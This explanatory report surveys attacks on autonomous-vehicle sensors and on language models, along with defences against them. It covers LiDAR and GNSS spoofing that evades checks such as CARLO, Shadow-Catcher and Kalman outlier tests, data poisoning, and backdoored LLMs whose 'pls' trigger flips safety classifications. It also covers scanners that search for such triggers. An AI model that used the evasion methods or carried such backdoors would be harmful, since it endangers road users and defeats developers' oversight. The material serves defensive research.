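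To compare data, vehicles must share what they detect. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, a 2023 paper, proposes that each vehicle broadcast a map of free and occupied areas. If one vehicle reports an area as free and another as occupied, one of the vehicles is faulty or malicious, and the software marks the area as unknown. The software then compares the final list of objects with the combined map. Every object should overlap an occupied area, and every occupied area on the road should contain an object.

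Sharing data between vehicles also gives attackers a new input to falsify. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a malicious vehicle that gets past existing checks by slightly shifting the reported positions of objects. The paper proposes a defence, PoseGuard, that examines objects individually and focuses on those that matter for safety. A delivery vehicle alone on a street has no other vehicle to compare with, so comparing vehicles' data can only supplement other checks.

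### Shadows and blocked laser pulses

A solid object blocks a LiDAR's pulses, leaving an empty region, or shadow, behind it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) found that three leading detectors did not account for these shadows. The team moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones to between five and eight metres in front of the vehicle. These sets had far fewer points than a real car at that distance, but all three detectors still reported the cars. An attacker could therefore create a false car from about 60 points around 80% of the time.

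The team's defence, CARLO, checks each detected car for pulses that seem to have passed through it. It first calculates

g = N_behind / N_all

where N_all is the number of LiDAR points in the frustum containing the car, and N_behind is the number of those points beyond the car. If 60 false points stand in front of 1,500 real ones, g is about 0.96, which is much too high for a solid car.

This calculation takes about five milliseconds but leaves some cases uncertain. For those, CARLO divides the box around the car into 25-centimetre cells and calculates how much of the box the pulses crossed. This second step takes about 100 milliseconds, but few cars need it, so the average for both steps is 8.5 milliseconds per car.

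CARLO cut the average success rate of the attacks from about 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the cars it rejected were false, and the real ones it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. The team also tried an adaptive attack that shrank the detected box, but it failed.

CARLO works poorly for pedestrians and cyclists, which return fewer points than cars. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, examined the shadow itself. If the LiDAR is at height H and the far side of an object of height h is at distance d, the shadow's length is

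l = d × h / (H − h)

If a LiDAR is mounted two metres above the ground, an object 1.5 metres high with its far side eight metres away casts a 24-metre shadow. Shadow-Catcher searches the shadow for points and gives more weight to those near the object or the shadow's centre line.

Shadow-Catcher detected 94% of false cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. The recorded street scenes had about five objects each. At ten scans per second, that would mean three or four false alarms every second, so a vehicle couldn't safely delete every flagged object.

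Shadows can also reveal objects that an attacker has hidden. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) searched for shadows with no detected object in front of them and could estimate the missing object's distance precisely. This method may work less well against high-frequency removal, because that attack scatters false points that could fill the shadow.

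### How later attacks evaded these checks

Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt both defences, whose code was not public, and found several ways around them. When they placed a false car 30 metres away, CARLO barely reduced the attack's success. LiDAR points are sparser at that distance, so a few false ones look more like a real car. An attacker could start with a distant false car and bring it closer. By the time CARLO could detect it, the tracker would already have a history for it.

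CARLO can also make a vehicle ignore a real car. If an attacker adds false points behind the car, the pulses seem to have passed through it, so CARLO rejects the car as fake. With 200 false points, the attack succeeded at least 40% of the time for some cars 50 metres away.

The frustum attack, which places false points in line with a real car, was even more successful. Between 92.3% and 100% of these attacks still worked with CARLO running, depending on the detector. Against Shadow-Catcher, the success rate ranged from 57.8% to 91.0% across five detectors.

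In the same tests, Shadow-Catcher rejected between 64% and 97% of real objects, compared with 6.9% in the original study. Hallyburton and colleagues explain that the original study used hand-labelled boxes and tuned its settings on the test data, whereas a vehicle has only its detector's less accurate boxes. Their rebuilt version of Shadow-Catcher may also have differed from the original. An owner should ask for results measured with the detector the vehicle uses.

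Hau and colleagues designed Shadow-Catcher for objects within ten metres and attackers who can add up to 200 points. In a LiDAR that records one echo per pulse, each false point replaces a real one, so an attacker who replaces every point that a real object would have blocked also creates a normal shadow. Hau and colleagues accept that no defence would work against such an attacker. Sato and colleagues have since added more than 6,000 points on an older LiDAR. Shadow checks are probably more useful with newer sensors, whose random timing makes it hard to place points accurately.

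### Detecting mirror images

In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) tested earlier defences on recordings of mirror attacks. CARLO missed all 191 false vehicles, as did ADoPT, which checks for consistency over time. Shadow-Catcher couldn't distinguish the false vehicles from real ones.

MirrorGuard, the team's defence, first looks for large, flat surfaces that could be mirrors. A mirror is opaque, so a point that seems to lie behind one must be a reflection. Reflections are also dim because the light hits the mirror twice, leaving only ρ² of the light if the mirror reflects a fraction ρ each time. MirrorGuard confirms the pattern over several scans and then deletes the points, since the vehicle might brake for them even if its detector couldn't identify the object.

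On nine recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the false vehicle's points and 483 of the 22.9 million other points. It takes 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor and needs no new sensor, so it is the most practical recent result here for a vehicle already on the road.

The recordings all show a vehicle moving at about 8 km/h. In simulations at 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the false vehicle in two of ten drives because that vehicle appeared in too few scans. Making the reflection about twice as bright lowered the share of points removed from 98.7% to 81.6%. MirrorGuard also doesn't address mirrors that hide objects.

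### Testing a position against its expected error

The standard test of a position is the outlier check that many Kalman filters use. It divides the squared gap between the measurement, z, and the predicted position, x, by the gap's expected variance:

q = (z − x)² / S

Here S is the sum of P and R, the variances of the prediction and the sensor reading. If the errors follow a normal distribution, q exceeds the usual limit of 3.84 for only 5% of genuine readings. For two coordinates, q = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the vector of gaps and S is a matrix, and the 5% limit is 5.99. If the receiver reports once a second, a 5% rate still rejects a genuine reading about every 20 seconds, so some designers set a higher limit.

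Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and the satellite receiver 0.4 metres, so S = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If an attacker suddenly moves the reported position by three metres, q = 9/0.25 = 36, and the software rejects the reading.

If the attacker moves the false position by ten centimetres per reading, the estimate follows it, because the software moves its estimate P/S = 36% of the way towards each measurement. The gap between the measurement and the estimate settles at 0.10/0.36, or about 0.28 metres, which gives q ≈ 0.31, well below the limit. After 30 readings, the estimate is about 2.8 metres off, and the test has not rejected any of them. This calculation leaves out ordinary noise and assumes no other sensor corrects the position.

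Averaging the gaps can reveal the drift, because genuine errors fall on both sides while the gaps caused by the drift all fall on one side. The average of n gaps has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so a 5% test on the average would detect this drift after about 16 readings, by which point the estimate is 1.4 metres off. A slower attacker can move the estimate farther before being detected. At two centimetres per reading, detection takes about 315 readings, and by then the estimate is more than six metres off.

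An independent measurement is therefore more useful than a stricter limit. The delivery vehicle could compare its satellite position with its wheel rotation and LiDAR position before combining them, since fusion can give the false signal more weight. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, the attacker's main difficulty is keeping the false signal uninterrupted, so the vehicle should also log short interruptions and sudden changes in signal strength.

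### Filtering training text

A language model developer can limit how much text comes from any one source. A cap per website stops a single site from supplying thousands of false pages, but someone who posts comments on thousands of sites stays below the cap. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find newly added comments.

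Only 5.5% of the pages carrying researchers' planted comments passed Dolma 3's rule-based, language and quality filters. Removing duplicate pages had no further effect, because two different pages aren't duplicates just because they carry the same comment. Comparing individual paragraphs could catch repeated comments, but an attacker can use a language model to word each one differently.

These filters don't test whether a page is true. A planted comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed them. When the team had GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise comments using feedback from the filters, the comments didn't become significantly more likely to pass. The filters evaluate whole pages, so an attacker would probably gain more by choosing better pages than by revising the comments.

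In the team's test, rewriting documents removed nearly all random characters but left about two thirds of false claims. A planted trigger remained in only 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answers that accompanied it remained in 70%. Rewriting is therefore a promising defence against backdoors with strange triggers, though a trigger made of ordinary words might survive.

Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from the rest or form a suspicious group. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports mixed results for one such method, CUBE, which works well when the trigger is a change in writing style. The review also notes that defences developed for classification don't carry over to generated text, because it has no fixed set of labels to compare.

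The NSA guidance recommends checking whether independent sources agree when using web crawls, which is a more direct test of a claim. This check can also protect a model that fetches documents during use. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes an earlier method in which the model answers from each document separately, then answers again using the keywords that appear most often. One false page then affects only one of the first answers.

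### False alarms among a billion documents

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poisoned documents are very rare. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a simple backdoor in earlier experiments. A filter catches all 250 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean documents. The share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

250 / (250 + 0.001 × 1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.025%

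That is about one in 4,000, among a million false alarms. At one minute per document, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to check them all.

A second filter with the same error rate would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. In practice, both filters may flag the same unusual but genuine pages, such as poetry or computer code.

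The developer can also discard all the flagged documents without reading them. Losing 0.1% of the data does little harm, unless most of that 0.1% comes from a dialect or specialist subject with little other text. But the developer wouldn't find out that anyone had attacked the model. The filter also has to catch enough of the planted documents. If an attacker plants 1,000 and the backdoor needs 250, a filter that catches 750 still leaves enough for the attack to work.

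### Training separate models and taking a vote

Filters and outlier detection offer no guarantee, and attackers who understand these methods have often evaded them. A certified defence sets a mathematical limit on the effect that a given number of false records can have. Levine and Feizi introduced one such defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, in 2020. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer.

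Each record goes into one part, so it can affect only one model. Suppose 11 models classify a road sign, and eight vote for "stop" while three vote for "speed limit". Changing two records can change at most two votes, which leaves "stop" ahead by six to five. Changing three could reverse the result. In general, if the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the answer is safe against k changed records when

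V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

If no more than k records in the original data are already poisoned, the vote gives the same answer it would have given without the poison. But this doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since models trained on clean data can be wrong too.

The number of models needed grows quickly with the number of false records. To withstand 250 false records, an answer must win by at least 501 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models. The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Divided among 501 models, those tokens would leave each with about 520 million. At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which would write far worse than the 13-billion-parameter model. All 501 models would also have to run for every word or part of a word.

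The guarantee assumes that one false record can change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. In the road sign example, an attacker has to change three votes. If each vote takes at least five false labels to change, the answer is safe against 14 false labels instead of two.

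On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their method with ten models guaranteed safety against up to 26.5% more false labels, at the median, than the older method did with 1,000 models. This makes voting look much more practical for image classifiers. But the result covers only changed labels, not changed images, and the main experiments used a mathematical idealisation of very wide neural networks.

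Voting is harder for generated text, because changing one word can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish between guaranteeing that no part of the answer can change and guaranteeing that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, even if the wording changes. The second guarantee is often easier to provide. If 11 models split eight to three between two harmless words, three changed votes could alter the winner, but a harmful word with no votes would need five changed votes to win outright.

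With this method, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that an AI agent would not make certain harmful tool calls when an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. In practical backdoor tests, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. These results apply to fine-tuning and to training on people's preferences, not to a model's original training on web text. Running many models also slows answers. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

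The delivery company could use voting more efficiently by dividing its recordings by source. If every recording from one district goes to the same model, someone who spoofs sensors at a single junction can affect only one vote, however many false recordings they create. Each model would be trained on fewer kinds of street, so the company would have to check that the combined models still detect pedestrians as reliably as a single model trained on all the recordings.

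## Testing the defences and recovering from an attack

A defence often looks strong until someone designs an attack against it. CARLO, a check on LiDAR data, looked strong until the frustum attack. Defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules). Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

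### Designing a test

A convincing test uses the complete vehicle, because later software can correct a detector's error or make it worse. It also needs four sets of runs:

| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | How well the vehicle normally drives | False alarms, and any harm to normal driving |
| **Attack** | Whether the attack works at all | Whether the defence stops it |

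Tests need to include runs with an attack and no defence. Otherwise, when an attack fails, the testers can't tell whether the defence worked or the laser was badly aimed.

The test attack should be a real physical signal aimed at a vehicle moving at its normal speed. The testers should know how the defence works and have time to adapt the attack to it. They should also finalise the defence's settings before the test, since Shadow-Catcher's low false alarm rate came partly from settings tuned on the test data.

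False alarms are easier to judge per hour of driving than per reading. At ten readings a second, a check that wrongly flags one reading in 100,000 raises a false alarm about every three hours. If each alarm stops the vehicle, the company will probably turn the check off.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the testers attack the vehicle 300 times and every attack fails. If an attack really succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

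p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If testers run 300 attack trials and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the attack's true success rate is below about 1%. To bring that limit down to one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a successful attack.

The trials must also be independent. LiDAR scans from the same drive share the same weather, road and laser alignment, so 300 scans from 30 drives are not 300 independent trials. If the testers count each drive as one trial, the limit rises to about 10%.

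Test results apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. Even if 300 attempts to replay a LiDAR's pulses fail, a flood of random pulses might still work, and a real attacker will look for a method the testers left out.

### From the laboratory to the product

The traffic sign study by Wang, Xie and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, was the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial systems. Earlier researchers had mostly attacked academic models. Their attacks generally worked less well on commercial products, though some succeeded every time against certain functions.

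A calculation shows how much the products' memory for signs could contribute to this. Suppose a stop sign is in view for three seconds at 30 frames per second, and the system remembers the sign after reading it once. An attacker with a 99% chance of hiding the sign in each frame would hide it in all 90 frames only about 40% of the time. But an attacker who wants the system to register a fake sign needs only one success, so even a 5% chance per frame would give a 99% chance of succeeding. These figures only illustrate how the same memory can make it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one, because they assume independent frames and a product that needs only one reading.

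An attack that works on a laboratory model may therefore fail on a product. But a low average success rate across products doesn't protect the owner of a product on which the attack always works. Defences can also perform differently outside the laboratory, so the delivery company should test the vehicle it uses and repeat the test after major software updates.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

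Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain its trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 language models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In some of them, adding "pls" to a harmful request made the model classify the request as safe. On four standard tests, the backdoored models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of that of matching clean models.

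One of the four tests, TruthfulQA, did show a difference. It checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and some scores changed by up to 10%. Scores fell in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models trained to write negatively. But the researchers could see these changes only because they had trained a clean counterpart for each model, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have.

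### Searching for an unknown trigger

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens has 130,000 possible one-token triggers but about 17 billion two-token ones.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by exploiting the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The team's scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

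1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then has it generate text under 510 different settings. Some of this text reproduces training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the generated text.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its output differs sharply from normal.
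4. It ranks the strings by these signs.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

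The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send questions to a model can't use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, so the delivery company can't rely on it to check a LiDAR detector.

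Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They added about 24,000 random tokens to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. However, the researchers had deliberately included the real trigger among the candidates, and a defender couldn't do that without already knowing it.

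Many other tokens also caused harmful behaviour. In one model, 97% of the random tokens changed the safety classification, so the real trigger didn't stand out. A developer shouldn't release a model that is so easy to mislead, but this weakness doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. None of the three more sophisticated search methods found the real triggers, and they produced general jailbreaks instead.

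A method from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It takes a second model, assumed to be clean, and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations (the numbers a model computes internally) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. For each new prompt x, the defender calculates

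s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(x) − g_l(x)‖

where h_l and g_l are the activations of the suspect and the second model at layer l, and the sum covers all layers. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in an unusual way.

One of the test backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts containing the trigger scored about 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts that didn't activate the backdoor scored about three above. A defender who doesn't know the trigger will mostly see these similar prompts, but their scores can still reveal which subject to investigate. For another backdoor, prompts similar to the trigger scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary ones, which is a very weak clue.

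Haselhorst and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that trained the suspect model to resemble the clean one. The attack could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This result is encouraging, but the attack was only one way of evading the method, and the defender still needs a clean model to start with.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

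A public puzzle shows how uncertain a search for backdoors can be when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Jane Street, a trading firm, planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each and gave entrants all the weights. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants compared these models with the original and found strings that made them repeat words endlessly, but still weren't sure that these were the planted triggers. Finding no trigger in a finished model is therefore some evidence that it is clean, but much weaker evidence than a well-controlled training dataset would provide.

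### When the vehicle detects spoofing

The delivery vehicle should immediately stop using the suspect sensor, without waiting for an investigation, and switch to a mode that is safe with the remaining sensors. The following table gives a starting point, which the company would need to adapt to its own vehicle.

| Suspect input | What the vehicle can still use | Safer mode |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Cameras and radar | Drive more slowly, then stop off the road if visibility is poor |
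| Camera | LiDAR, radar and the map | Avoid junctions with traffic lights, or ask a remote operator for help |
| GNSS | LiDAR, wheel rotation and motion sensors | Continue only while the position remains certain enough |
| Several sensors, or an unknown one | Whatever still passes independent checks | Stop away from traffic and call an operator |

A safe speed depends on how far the remaining sensors can reliably detect an obstacle. If the vehicle takes t seconds to react and brakes at a metres per second squared, its speed v has to satisfy

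vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

where d is the reliable detection distance. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at four metres per second squared, the vehicle can drive at up to 39 km/h if it can see 20 metres ahead, but only 26 km/h if it can see ten.

After detecting a spoofed sensor, a vehicle should go back to an estimate saved before the first suspicious reading and recalculate from its other sensors. If it only ignores the spoofed sensor's future readings, it may keep errors from earlier ones, such as a shifted position estimate or a false object in the tracker. It may then reject correct readings because they disagree with the false position, as Apollo's software did in the FusionRipper experiments.

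An attacker may also want to trigger the vehicle's safer fallback mode. If one false echo can make the vehicle stop in a traffic lane, the attacker can block a road without spoofing any other part of the system. The company should therefore test the fallback mode as thoroughly as the detector and decide in advance when the vehicle may use the sensor again. A few normal readings aren't enough, since a GNSS receiver can remain impaired after the false signal stops.

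To help investigators, the vehicle should continuously store the last minute or so of raw sensor data and save it permanently when an alarm occurs. Raw data matter because processing may discard a second echo or a burst of noise that would identify the attack. The vehicle should also save its clock readings, software version and the result of each check. The company can then look for similar alarms from other vehicles at the same place. Nobody should use the recording for training until someone has inspected it.

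### Repairing a poisoned model

If false records have already entered training, the developer has to repair the model as well as remove the data:

1. Block the source, so that no more of its records enter training or reach the model through a search. Keep a copy as evidence.
2. Find every record from that source, including copies published elsewhere.
3. List the model versions trained on those records. Include any models that the developer fine-tuned from those versions or trained on their output.
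4. Withdraw the affected versions, or disable the functions that could cause harm, and restore an earlier version if it is clean.
5. Retrain without the false records, then test the new version before release.

Provenance records can make the second and third steps much faster. Suppose the police find a spoofing laser beside a junction and establish that someone used it during the first two weeks of March. If the delivery company recorded where and when each vehicle collected its data, it can pick out the recordings from that junction and find the models trained on them. Without these records, it might have to discard every recording from the period or check each one by hand.

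A language model's developer can use the web address, collection time and hash of each document in the same way. With a log of the order in which training used the documents, the developer could also identify which copies of the model were saved before training reached the first false document.

Going back to a copy of the model saved before it saw any false data may not save much work. If 250 false documents are scattered randomly through training, the first will appear, on average, after only 1/251 of the run, or about 0.4%, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of the training. If the false records entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can keep the original model and repeat just the fine-tuning, which takes far less computation.

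"Machine unlearning" methods try to remove a behaviour without full retraining, but they are less reliable. *Position* (2026) cites experiments in which existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning, even when given the exact set of false examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a better result for models that summarise text. With 10% of the training data poisoned, its method reversed about 85% of the effect, while full retraining reversed all of it.

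Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their models. Removing half of the attention heads, which are components that relate different parts of a text to each other, cut the success rate of one kind of backdoor from about 21% to 10%. It also lowered the models' score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Deleting 90% of the parts made another kind of backdoor more effective, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor, but not dependably. These methods may be useful while the developer prepares a replacement, but retraining without the false records is safer.

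Inputs saved from the incident can help the developer test the repaired model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can reconstruct some trigger rules from examples. The proof applies if the rule entered training only through the labels on poisoned examples, and the defender has the model's weights and as many representative, correctly labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender can then repeat the attacker's training procedure, and the resulting model will recognise new triggers about as well as the poisoned one does. A single incident is unlikely to provide that many examples, so the developer should save every suspicious input.

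Before the new version is released to the public, it should be tested on the inputs that caused the original failures, on variations of the suspected trigger, and on the ordinary accuracy tests. Microsoft's experience with its chatbot Tay shows why. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day of its launch in March 2016, after it learned offensive statements from its users. A week later, the company accidentally put it back online during testing, and Tay posted more inappropriate messages before Microsoft took it down again.
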